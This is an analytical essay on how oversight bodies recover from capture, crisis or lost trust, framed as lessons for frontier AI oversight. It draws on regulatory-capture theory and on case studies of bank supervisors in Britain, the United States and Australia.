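# How oversight institutions recover after capture, crisis or loss of public trust, and what this means for bodies that oversee frontier AI

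## How oversight bodies fail and how recovery can be measured

Oversight bodies are public or private organisations whose job is to check the conduct of others. For example, drug agencies decide whether medicines may go on sale, bank supervisors examine lenders' books, and election commissions count votes and rule on complaints. All oversight bodies fail sometimes, and a few fail so badly that people ask whether they should exist. Some of these recover, some recover and then relapse, and some never recover. Governments and companies are now setting up oversight bodies for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These bodies are young, so most of the evidence on recovery has to come from older fields: banking, medicines, elections, nuclear power, oil and aviation.

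### Three kinds of failure

An oversight body can fail in at least three ways. It can be captured, meaning that it consistently serves those it oversees, or the government of the day, instead of the public. It can miss a crisis, even if it is trying to do its job. Or it can lose public trust, when all or much of the public stops believing that it is competent or fair. People confuse these failures because they often occur together, but each can happen alone.

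Plenty of crises need no capture to explain them. Jeroen van der Heijden (2022), in *Regulatory failure*, a review of the academic literature, lists duller causes, such as regulators who lack information, rules copied from a setting where they worked into one where they don't, and agencies without the power to enforce anything. One example is a salmonella outbreak in the United States in 2009 that killed nine people and sickened 700. The rules let producers test the same batch again and again until a test came back clean. Suppose a test misses a contaminated batch one time in ten. Ten tests then give about a 65 percent chance of at least one clean result. Nobody has to be in anybody's pocket for a rule like that to fail. (Somebody might have lobbied for the loose rule, of course, but only evidence about how officials wrote it could show that.)

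An oversight body can lose public trust even when it does its job well. An election commission can count every ballot correctly and still lose the confidence of half the country, because the losing side has a motive to doubt the count and no easy way to check it. A captured body can also keep the public's confidence for years, until something goes badly wrong.

### How capture works

The classic account of capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and make sure it operates for their benefit. Only the state has the power to compel, and firms want it to use that power to provide subsidies, keep out new competitors, restrict substitute products and fix prices.

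Stigler used oil import quotas to explain why a democracy would adopt policies that favor an industry over the public. He estimated that the quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, which is about $25 for each of some 200 million people. That was too little to make studying oil quotas worthwhile, especially since a voter gets one ballot every few years to cover hundreds of issues. Refiners gained a great deal from the quotas, and they could offer a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. A politician who refused ten large industries would face a well-funded effort from each to elect someone more compliant.

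Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. In his best test, he examined the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from railroads. Limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where rail hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to railroads. These three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A similar test on occupational licensing gave even weaker results, as Stigler admitted.

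Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, for favouring the railroads. Stigler thought this made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that the commission would change only if its political support changed and commissioners were rewarded for something other than their usefulness to the railroads. If he was right, stern speeches and new codes of ethics will not reform a captured body, but a change in who supports it might.

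### How to tell whether a body is captured

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that later scholars adopted Stigler's conclusion eagerly but with too little care. They usually looked at who gained from a rule and inferred that the winners had arranged it. But almost every rule benefits somebody, so this method nearly always finds capture. Their favourite piece of evidence, quoted ever since, is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, assured a railroad president that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railroads' views. The letter is a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, not direct evidence of what the commission went on to do.

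Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to show three things:

- what the public interest required, stated definitely enough that a critic could prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that and toward what the industry wanted;
- deliberate action by the industry to bring the shift about, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Very few cases meet this standard. The closest they find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now-abolished American airline regulator, which according to Stigler had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even in that case, they consider the proof of the industry's role incomplete.

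In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012), the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro proposes a much less demanding test. Where an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour, Shapiro would presume capture and leave the agency or the firms to rebut it. Carpenter and Moss accept that their stricter test will miss some real capture, because firms don't usually put their intentions in writing, while Shapiro's will sometimes wrongly find capture where an agency agreed with industry because industry was right. The stricter test seems better for judging a body's history, but Shapiro's is more useful for early warning because the stricter one would detect capture far too late.

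Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when it isn't. Capture can either strengthen or weaken regulation. Stigler worried about firms using regulation to shut out rivals, whereas much of the recent concern is about what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules softened or left unenforced. Abolishing a body that suffers from corrosive capture would remove whatever limits it still places on those firms.

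### The routes in

The best-known route to capture is the prospect of a job at a regulated firm. Officials who hope to work for such a firm later, or who came from one and plan to return, have a reason not to antagonize it.

Industry can also influence an agency more subtly through the information it supplies, which can sway even honest officials. Shapiro reports a study by Wendy Wagner and co-authors of 39 rules on hazardous air pollutants at the US Environmental Protection Agency. On average, industry filed 81 percent of the comments on a rule, while public interest groups filed none on more than half of the rules. Before publishing a proposal, the agency had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry per rule and 0.7 with public interest groups. Officials who hear mostly from one side may come to see its account as the natural one. It is less clear whether this changes the rules.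 Wagner's team found that most of the changes the agency made favored industry, but other studies did not find such an effect.

This overlaps with a third route, a shared outlook, which Carpenter and Moss, following the legal scholar James Kwak, call cultural capture. Regulators and the people they regulate attend the same meetings, use the same vocabulary and come to find the same things unthinkable. The officials may not realize this has happened. This route is also the hardest to prove, because under Carpenter and Moss's test a change in outlook counts as capture only if a firm worked to produce it, however bad its effects.

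Political pressure can also make oversight fail. Shapiro describes presidents appointing agency heads who oppose the agency's mission, legislators underfunding it, and procedural requirements accumulating until an important rule takes five years or more to finish. A legislature can also create a conflict from the start by telling one agency both to promote an industry and to police it. Most of this literature is about capture by business, but the obvious potential captor of an election commission is the ruling party, which can apply pressure without going through an industry.

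### Independence on paper and in practice

The standard defence against these pressures is independence, which can be formal or actual, and the two often differ. Formal independence is protection written into law. It covers who appoints the head and for how long, where the budget comes from, what powers the body has, and whether there is removal protection, a rule that the head or members can be dismissed only for stated causes. Actual independence is the freedom from outside pressure that a body shows in its decisions, regardless of its legal protections.

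Protection from removal does not stop a government from declining to renew a regulator's term. In Portugal, the head of the competition authority, Abel Mateus, quarrelled with ministers over aggressive action against former state-owned utilities, and the government declined to renew his term when it ended.

Two studies suggest that a regulator's independence in law is a weak predictor of its independence in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compared 16 European regulators and found that formal independence accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less so. The study concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty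 and Koop, 2012) found a modest effect across 87 agencies in Western Europe. Its measure of actual independence combined how often agency heads changed with how often they left within six months of a change of government. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence went with an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation in actual independence. The strength of the rule of law in the country mattered far more.

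These results conflict less than they seem to. The study of 16 regulators had such a wide margin of error that it could easily have missed a modest effect, so the larger study deserves more weight. But its turnover figures can't distinguish an independent head from one who keeps the job by doing whatever ministers want. Nor do they measure independence from industry.

The law may also affect the quality of an oversight body's work. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that those with more formal independence did better work. It found no such gain from formal accountability to politicians.

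Governments also have mixed reasons for granting independence. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi, 2005) traced the spread of independent regulators across 17 European countries. Some governments wanted to reassure investors or stop their successors from undoing their policies. But countries also copied one another, and in those cases the symbolism of having an independent regulator mattered more than what the regulator did. A government that set up a body largely for its symbolic value may not defend it strongly when it comes under attack.

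### Reputation and trust

An agency's reputation can protect it, as statutes can. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by several audiences at once. Daniel Carpenter's earlier historical work, which Hanretty and Koop summarise, traced the real autonomy of some American agencies in the early twentieth century to the reputations they had built among broad and varied networks of supporters. It is politically risky to bully an agency that farmers, doctors and newspapers all admire. Agencies therefore have good reason to guard their reputations. This makes them careful, but it can also make them slow to admit a mistake after a failure.

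Trust matters most when nobody yet knows whether a decision was right. The legal scholar Rebecca Bratspies stresses in *Regulatory Trust* that regulators often have to rule on risks that science has not settled. People who cannot judge a decision judge the institution that made it instead. Bratspies cites organisational research in which people who trusted an institution found it easier to accept decisions that went against them. Winning that acceptance is most of the challenge for an election commission or a licensing authority.

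Researchers who study organisations commonly separate three grounds for trust. Ability means that the body can do the job. Goodwill means that it cares about the people it is supposed to protect, and integrity that it is honest and keeps to its principles. (Bratspies's own list for regulators is expertise, stewardship and transparency, which overlaps with this one without matching it exactly.)

Evidence that restores trust in an agency's competence may not restore trust in its honesty. If an agency missed a defect because it had no engineers, it needs to hire some and then catch a defect. If it saw the defect and hid the file, hiring engineers doesn't address why people stopped believing it. *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, by Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, follows a British utility company after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. It examines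 a sequence of open investigation, accurate explanation, apology, penance and reform of the underlying systems. The study covers only one company, which was not a regulator, but the order makes sense because people are unlikely to credit a reform if they still don't know what happened.

It is harder to say how a body can repair broken goodwill, because research on trust repair has concentrated on ability and integrity (Langlinais, 2022, *Care to Walk in My Shoes?*). Presumably the body has to change whom it listens to and do something for the people it neglected, but this is partly guesswork. *Repairing Trust in Organizations and Institutions* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015) sets out six mechanisms for restoring trust and concludes that no single one is reliable by itself.

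### Four measures of recovery

Recovery means a lasting improvement after a failure, and it takes four measures to judge it:

- Conduct: whether the body rules against powerful parties when the evidence calls for it.
- Results: whether it catches or prevents the next problem of the kind it missed.
- Trust: whether the public, and those who lose by a decision, accept the body as competent and fair, as surveys and their behaviour show.
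- Durability: whether the reforms survive changes of government and fading public attention.

A hypothetical ferry inspectorate shows how an oversight body can do well on conduct and public trust but still fail on results. After a corroded ferry sinks, it emerges that inspectors had been approving hulls without looking at them, and parliament replaces the leadership. The inspectorate clearly passes on conduct when its new chief grounds half the fleet of the country's largest operator, on good evidence and over the prime minister's objections. Passengers tell pollsters that they trust the inspectorate again, and even the operator pays its fines without going to court. But the inspectors, who now look at every hull, still rely on the naked eye, which cannot find rust under fresh paint, and four years later a second ferry sinks for the same reason. Anyone who had judged the inspectorate in its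 third year by its decisions and poll numbers would have concluded that it had recovered.

People care most about results, but results are the hardest measure to interpret because disasters are rare. If a type of accident happens on average once in twenty years, an unreformed body still has about a 60 percent chance of going a decade without one. Smaller signals help, such as near misses, defects found and recalls ordered. Durability also takes time to judge, because a reform that looks solid after two years may not yet have faced a hostile minister. European politicians have attacked independent agencies they created, and *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) examines when such attacks end with the government taking powers back.

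### What a handful of cases can show

The evidence comes from a small number of cases, none of them an experiment, and the cases are not a representative sample. Historians and official inquiries write about famous collapses, so bodies that had minor problems and quietly fixed them leave little record. Bodies chosen at their worst moment will also tend to look better later, whether or not anyone intervenes.

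Reforms also come in bundles. After a disaster, a government may pass a new law, appoint a new head, double the agency's budget and split it in two, all within a year or so and under press attention. If things improve, we can't tell from the history alone which change was responsible, or whether the attention would have been enough, because we can't observe how the old agency would have done over the same period. Van der Heijden adds that judging any regulator means asking "compared with what?", and that people press this question on regulators who claim success but tend to forget it when alleging failure.

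A small number of cases can disprove a general claim more easily than it can support one. A single body that stayed captured despite strong removal protection would show that such protection does not guarantee recovery, and a single body that recovered without it would show that it is not always necessary. Arguing that a reform helped requires a record of the order of events, a plausible account of how the reform changed particular decisions, and ideally a similar body that went without the reform and fared worse.

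## Bank regulators in Britain, the United States and Australia

Bank supervision comes closer than most fields to offering such a comparison. The financial crisis of 2008 hit many countries within weeks, their regulators had different designs and histories, and official inquiries later recorded what supervisors had known and when. Supervisors do two kinds of work. Prudential supervision checks that a bank or insurer can absorb losses and still pay its depositors or policyholders, and conduct supervision checks that it treats its customers honestly.

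### Britain before 2008

From 1998 a single body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), did both jobs for British banks. In October 2008 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) could no longer fund itself from one day to the next, and the government put in £45.5 billion to keep it open. The FSA investigated, and in December 2010 it said in a brief statement that it would take no action against the bank's leaders. MPs wanted more, and a year later the FSA published *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), an unusually frank account of its own mistakes.

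RBS was short of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and of liquidity, the ready cash that meets withdrawals. The FSA later estimated that RBS's best-quality capital was about 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007. Under the rules regulators agreed after the crisis, such a bank would need at least 9.5 percent. The FSA's leaders rarely discussed whether banks were sound. Between January 2006 and July 2007, its board considered 61 major topics, only one of which concerned the soundness of banks. Two of its executives reported another 339 items to the board, and six of those concerned bank soundness. Two of the six dealt with the rival bids by RBS and Barclays for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, but they covered which country's regulator should take the lead, not the risks of the deal.

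The board spent most of its time on conduct, because Britain had just been through several mis-selling scandals and bank failures seemed unlikely. Staffing reflected the same priorities. Seven people supervised RBS at the start of 2005. FSA managers then adopted a strategy of "fewer, better staff", and the team had shrunk to four and a half by October 2007, when RBS and its partners completed their takeover of ABN AMRO, the largest in banking history. In June 2011 the team had 23 people.

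FSA supervisors held 511 meetings with RBS between January 2005 and October 2008, more than the average for its peers. In 2005 they identified its commercial property lending as a key risk and considered capping the bank's lending. They decided that growth was a matter for the bank's board and asked for better stress tests instead. RBS made little apparent progress on those, but the FSA did not reconsider a cap. As was normal, the supervisors sent the bank's chief executive a draft of the 2005 assessment letter. He proposed changes, and they accepted two that the FSA's reviewers later thought they should have refused. By 2007 they had granted RBS a "regulatory dividend", meaning lighter supervision as a reward for good controls and cooperation.

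Ministers wanted light regulation. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". When Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) was stifling business, its chairman wrote back to reassure him, noting that only six FSA staff supervised HSBC, one of the largest banks in the world. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object.

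*How Can We Mitigate Capture in Financial Regulation?* (Pagliari, 2012) quotes Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, naming capture as one of the main problems before the crisis. But the record fits Carpenter and Moss's strict test poorly, because nobody has shown that the banks themselves brought about the FSA's approach. The approach looks more like the result of political pressure and a shared outlook, since regulators around the world also believed that financial innovation had made banks safer. That explanation calls for some caution, because "everyone thought so" is also the most comfortable one for a regulator to give. Adair Turner, the chairman who signed the report, had arrived in September 2008 and could criticise the old approach at little risk to himself. But letters, minutes and staffing numbers from before the crisis support the report's account.

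### The split of 2013 and what followed

Under an act of 2012, two bodies replaced the FSA in April 2013, before it could prove that it had changed. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct across the whole industry, and the soundness of smaller firms. Turner argued for the split on the grounds that a body with both jobs will neglect soundness in calm years, when customers complain loudly and bank failures seem remote, whereas a body responsible only for soundness has no other job to distract it.

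The same act also created a Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England to watch for risks to the financial system as a whole. *The symbolic politics of delegation* (Lombardi and Moschella, 2016) traces the debates that led to this committee and to similar bodies in the United States and the European Union, and concludes that each was mainly a quick fix to show the public that politicians were correcting their mistakes. That is a reason to watch closely whether these reforms last.

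The second British reform concerned individuals. The FSA's lawyers had concluded that they could not punish RBS's leaders, because poor commercial judgement broke no rule and a case needed proof of a particular person's wrongdoing. Turner suggested either making executives strictly liable for a bank's failure or automatically banning them from the industry unless they could show that they had argued against its causes. Parliament chose a milder system. Since March 2016, each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Ministers had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

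Regulators have used these powers sparingly. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined a former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. The regime may work more by deterrence than by punishment. In a PRA survey published in 2020, around 95 percent of firms said the regime had improved behaviour, although firms have a reason to give their own regulator favourable answers.

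The PRA's record is good, but the evidence for it is limited. No large British bank has failed since 2013. However, the state supported the whole economy during the pandemic, so the banks have not faced losses like those of 2008. The sale of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm in March 2023 is one small piece of evidence in the PRA's favour. The arm had become a separate company the year before, under PRA rules for foreign banks that take many deposits from British customers. This allowed the Bank of England to sell it to HSBC for £1 over a weekend when the American parent collapsed.

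The FCA did worse when tested by the case of London Capital & Finance, which sold bonds to ordinary savers and collapsed in January 2019. More than 11,000 people had invested about £237 million, according to the Treasury's announcement of the *Independent investigation into the FCA's regulation and supervision of London Capital & Finance*. The FCA had authorised the company for other business, and the company used this to reassure buyers. Issuing the bonds fell outside the FCA's remit, and staff who received warnings tended to treat that as a reason not to look further. Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge, concluded in 2020 that the investors had been entitled to more protection than they got. According to Financial Accountant's *FCA slammed over regulatory failings at collapsed minibond firm*, her report was also highly critical of Andrew Bailey, the FCA's former chief executive, who by then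 ran the Bank of England.

The FCA handled the aftermath better than the FSA had handled RBS. It apologised for its errors and accepted all nine recommendations addressed to it, as the FCA's *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* sets out. But the failure itself was similar to the one at RBS, because the regulator had the information and its staff did not believe that acting on it was their job. The FCA's narrower mandate had not fixed this, and it gave staff working at the edge of its remit a new reason to disregard a warning.

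Figures on enforcement and trust are harder to interpret. The FCA's fines fell from about £1.5 billion in 2014 to about £53 million in 2023, but most of the 2014 total came from one scandal over currency trading, so the fall does not show that the FCA became more lenient. In October 2025 the FCA proposed that car-finance lenders pay customers about £8.2 billion in compensation, which is evidence in its favour. People who lost money judge the FCA much more harshly. In November 2024 a cross-party group of MPs and peers, drawing on testimony from 175 people, called it "incompetent at best, dishonest at worst". The witnesses were not a random sample, and many had lost savings, but one of the four measures of recovery is acceptance by such people.

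Britain's post-crisis reforms are now under pressure. Before 2008 the FSA was legally required to consider the competitiveness of British finance. Parliament removed that duty after the crisis and in 2023 restored it in a stronger form, giving the PRA and FCA a secondary objective to promote growth and competitiveness. In November 2024 Rachel Reeves, who runs the Treasury in the Labour government elected that year, argued that the post-crisis rules had gone too far in trying to eliminate risk. In March 2025 the FCA abandoned most of a plan to name more of the firms it was investigating. That July the Treasury set out to halve the burden of the senior managers regime, and in December the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for bank capital from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets.

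Regulation has not returned to what it was in 2005. Safety still comes first in law, 13 percent is far above what RBS held, and a regulator can sensibly trim rules that cost more than they save. But Turner had promised that the PRA would stay focused when everyone else thought the risks were low. The PRA now faces pressure much like that on the FSA, so the next few years should properly test that promise.

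### The Office of Thrift Supervision and the choice of regulator

The United States also abolished a bank regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had failed for a different reason. An American bank can choose its charter, or operating licence, which largely determines who supervises it. Before 2011 a lender could be a national bank under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a state bank under its state and a federal agency, or a thrift, a lender specialising in mortgages, under the OTS. The OTS was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised, and larger thrifts paid more, so it lost income if a big one changed its charter.

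The OTS advertised itself accordingly. At a 2003 press event, its director took a chainsaw to a stack of regulations while banking lobbyists stood by with garden shears. The agency cut its staff by about a quarter in the early 2000s. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, gave up its national charter and moved to OTS supervision.

Washington Mutual, the agency's biggest thrift, shows how this affected supervision. A Senate investigation found in 2011 that the bank had provided between 12 and 15 percent of the agency's revenue. OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, yet the agency took almost no formal action and resisted when the federal deposit insurer wanted to lower the bank's rating. In an email the investigators published, the agency's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". The collapse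 of Washington Mutual in September 2008, with $307 billion in assets, was the largest bank failure in American history.

A single email and a suggestive share of revenue don't prove that the fees caused the leniency. Housing lenders failed under other regulators too, and thrifts would have suffered in a housing crash whoever supervised them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, offers better evidence that regulators differ. It compares how federal and state examiners treated the same state banks, many of which they take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. Because the rotation is fixed, this can't be explained by weaker banks drawing tougher examiners. A bank that can choose its supervisor therefore has something to gain by choosing, though the study cannot show how many banks choose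 for that reason.

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which abolished the OTS and divided its work among three existing agencies. The act also made it harder for a bank already in trouble with one regulator to move to another. Abolishing the OTS removed the agency with the strongest incentive to please its banks, but a weaker form of that incentive remains. Banks can still choose between a state and a national charter, and the Comptroller's office, which took over most of the OTS's thrifts, is still funded by fees from the banks it supervises.

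### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

In consumer protection, Dodd-Frank dealt more directly with lenders' ability to choose their regulator. It gave one new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the power to enforce consumer law at every large bank, whatever its charter, and at many lenders that were not banks, so a mortgage company could no longer avoid enforcement by changing its licence.

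The bureau's designers tried to protect it from attacks they expected from the industry and from Congress. A single director would run it for a five-year term, and the president could remove the director only for cause. Its money would come from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, so Congress could not cut off its funding through the annual budget. Few American agencies had stronger formal independence.

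The bureau was active for more than a decade, growing to about 1,700 staff and, by its own count, winning consumers $21 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief. Polls paid for by consumer groups found that large majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters supported it.

The protections then failed one after another. The Supreme Court struck down the removal protection in 2020, so each president could replace the director at will. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the director and made Russell Vought, the White House budget chief, the bureau's acting head. Vought ordered staff to stop most work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the coming quarter. The bureau dropped about twenty lawsuits, including one filed weeks earlier that accused Capital One of cheating customers out of more than $2 billion in interest. In April 2025 the administration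 tried to dismiss almost 1,500 employees, which would have left about 200, but a court blocked the dismissals. That summer Congress lowered the funding cap from 12 to 6.5 percent, which cut the year's maximum from about $823 million to about $446 million.

In late 2025 the administration argued that the Federal Reserve could lawfully pay the bureau only out of profits, which the Fed did not have at the time. A federal judge rejected the argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought asked the Fed for $145 million. The bureau entered 2026 still legally in existence and with most of its staff, but it was doing little of the enforcement that Congress had created it to do. A full appeals court was preparing to rehear the case over the mass dismissals.

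The funding rule was a good defence against a hostile legislature, the threat its designers had in mind, but it was useless against a hostile director, because the money arrives only when the director asks for it. Having a single director made the bureau more vulnerable, since control changed hands in a day. With a commission whose members served staggered terms, an opponent would normally have had to wait for several seats to fall vacant, though such terms help only where the president cannot dismiss commissioners at will. Public support in the polls did little to protect the bureau, since few voters choose a president because of a consumer agency.

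### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve gained more powers after the 2008 crisis and promised tougher supervision. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, tested that promise. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected over $100 billion more in withdrawals the next day, and regulators closed it.

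The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review shows that supervisors had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed. They had issued 54 formal findings against its parent company since 2019, and 31 were still open at the time of the failure, about three times the number at similar firms. But supervisors rarely took stronger action. In November 2021 they told the bank that its liquidity management fell below expectations, yet nine months later they still rated its liquidity satisfactory. The bank had been breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017. Examiners noted weaknesses there three years running before they issued a formal finding in November 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they could deliver it.

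A shortage of staff can explain only part of this. The team grew from about 8 people to 20 in 2021, when the bank moved into a category with stricter rules. The FSA had only slightly more people supervising RBS after the crisis, and RBS was a much larger bank. The new team found more problems, but it inherited good ratings from the old one and hesitated to overturn them so soon. The review describes examiners who kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus while the bank deteriorated. San Francisco staff had the formal authority to lower a rating, but in practice they first sought agreement from the Fed's board staff in Washington.

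Whether policy from the top also made supervisors timid is disputed. A 2018 law required the Fed to lighten its rules for mid-sized banks, and James (2023), in *Tamers of Finance*, dates a wider loosening of American bank rules "at the margins" from 2017, by which time the public had lost interest in the subject. The April 2023 review blamed both the looser rules and a change in supervisory policy. According to a passage quoted in JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO release reports*, pressure to reduce burdens on firms and to raise the burden of proof for supervisors made staff slower to act.

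A second review has rejected that explanation. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, hired the consulting firm Starling to re-examine the failure and announced the first findings in September 2026. Liezel Once (2026) reported in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* that staff "knew, or should have known" of the weaknesses by March 2022, but held back because of a long-standing culture in which doing nothing felt safer than risking a mistake. Bowman denied that the looser rules had caused the delays, and pointed out that Randal Quarles, who had overseen those rules, left his post in October 2021, before the problems became most apparent.

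That last point is weaker than it sounds, because instructions can outlast the person who gave them. The first review describes examiners in 2021 holding back from applying large-bank standards early because of what policymakers had told them. But the review also found the root cause of the delays hard to establish, so Bowman's doubts have some basis.

Neither review came from a disinterested party. Fed employees wrote the first in under seven weeks for Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr, although none of them had directly supervised the bank (Federal Reserve, *Preface*, 2023). An outside firm, Starling, wrote the second, but Bowman chose the firm, and its independence was in dispute before it reported (Campbell, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, 2026). The Fed published many confidential supervisory records with the first review, so that outsiders could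 check it, but has not released the full Starling report. Until it does, the first review's account of what supervisors were told deserves more weight.

Both reviews found that, fifteen years after the crisis, supervisors could identify problems but were still too reluctant to act on them in time. The Fed now requires examination teams to send the head of supervision monthly reports on any matter where they were unsure whether to act, which is a sensible response. But Bowman is also cutting the supervision division by about 30 percent, and Democratic senators have asked about reports that some examiners came under pressure or lost their posts after bank executives complained (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*). If those reports are true, examiners who think it safer to do nothing are right, and a monthly reporting requirement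 is unlikely to change their minds.

### Australia: HIH and the crisis of 2008

Australia separated prudential from conduct supervision in 1998, fifteen years before Britain. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) became responsible for the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) for conduct. APRA failed within three years. HIH, one of the country's largest insurers, collapsed in March 2001 owing up to A$5.3 billion more than it had. HIH had charged too little for its policies, set aside too little to pay claims, and used reinsurance contracts to hide the shortfall.

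The government appointed a royal commission, an outside inquiry that can compel witnesses. Its head, the judge Neville Owen, reported in 2003 that APRA had not caused the collapse but had missed a series of warnings and responded slowly to others. The agency was new and was merging staff from several predecessors, and many experienced people had left when its headquarters moved to Sydney. The solvency rules for insurers were also decades old and weak. HIH was therefore a regulatory failure with little sign of capture, and it suggests that splitting a regulator in two carries risks in the first few years.

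The government replaced APRA's part-time board with full-time executives who answered for its decisions, and Parliament tightened the capital rules for insurers. In 2002, APRA introduced two linked rating systems. The first scored how likely an institution was to fail and how much damage its failure would do. The second used that score to assign one of four levels of supervision, from routine monitoring to forced restructuring. A supervisor who gave an institution a poor score either committed APRA to act or had to explain why it should not. The link between assessment and action was weaker for the FSA's supervisors at RBS and the Fed's at Silicon Valley Bank.

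APRA faced its second test in 2008, and no Australian bank failed. Supervision deserves some of the credit. APRA had demanded more capital against riskier mortgages than international rules required, and in 2003 it had tested whether lenders could withstand a 30 percent fall in house prices. Several companies that APRA did not supervise did badly. RAMS, a mortgage lender that relied on short-term borrowing in the United States, could not renew its loans in August 2007, and the investment companies Allco and Babcock & Brown collapsed soon afterwards. This comparison suggests that supervision helped, but it is imperfect because firms that want to take large risks tend to set up where APRA can't supervise them.

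Australia was also lucky. China kept buying its iron ore and coal, the central bank had room to cut interest rates from 7.25 to 3 percent, and the government spent heavily to support demand. House prices fell only slightly, so the crash APRA had prepared its lenders for never came. The political scientists Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor have argued that Australian and Canadian banks had less reason to gamble on American mortgage securities because ordinary lending at home was so profitable. Government policy also helped by forbidding Australia's four largest banks to merge with one another, so none of them had to fear a takeover if its profits lagged.

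The banks also had help from the government. They borrowed heavily abroad, and when those markets froze in October 2008, the government guaranteed their deposits and new borrowing. Without the guarantee, some might have been in serious difficulty despite their capital. APRA's reforms probably made the banks safer, but it is impossible to tell from one crisis how much of the good result they explain. Iron ore exports also accounted for a good deal of it, so the banks' survival in 2008 doesn't prove that the reformed APRA worked.

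### The Hayne commission and the assessment of regulators

Ten years later a second royal commission found that both Australian regulators had been too lenient. Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, investigated misconduct in finance and reported in February 2019. Banks had charged customers for advice they never gave, and some had kept charging customers who had died. Hayne found that ASIC, the conduct regulator, rarely went to court over misconduct and that APRA never did. He thought ASIC should start by asking why it should not sue, rather than how it could settle a matter by agreement, as it usually did.

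APRA's good record in 2008 may have contributed to this. It preferred to correct banks privately, which suits a regulator worried about frightening depositors, and the method seemed to have worked. But private correction does little to deter misconduct that threatens customers but not the bank itself. The case also shows that a body can do well on results in one area while doing poorly on conduct in another, for related reasons.

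APRA and ASIC both changed course. The government gave them more than A$550 million in extra funding over four years. APRA had already gone to court in December 2018 to seek the disqualification of executives at the wealth manager IOOF, but it lost the case completely in 2019. That defeat makes its earlier caution easier to understand, though it hardly excuses its failure to try. More recently, both regulators have shown they will confront the largest banks. In 2025 APRA raised the extra capital it required of ANZ to A$1 billion because of weak risk management, and ASIC and ANZ agreed on penalties of A$240 million.

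Conduct regulation has had less encouraging results. Two investment funds, Shield and First Guardian, collapsed in 2024 and 2025 after about 11,000 people had put in more than A$1 billion of retirement savings. ASIC regulates such funds, and APRA supervises the pension trustees who offered them to savers. The collapses resemble that of London Capital & Finance, which had a similar number of victims, and suggest that neither Britain nor Australia has found a reliable way to spot a bad investment scheme while it is still taking investors' money.

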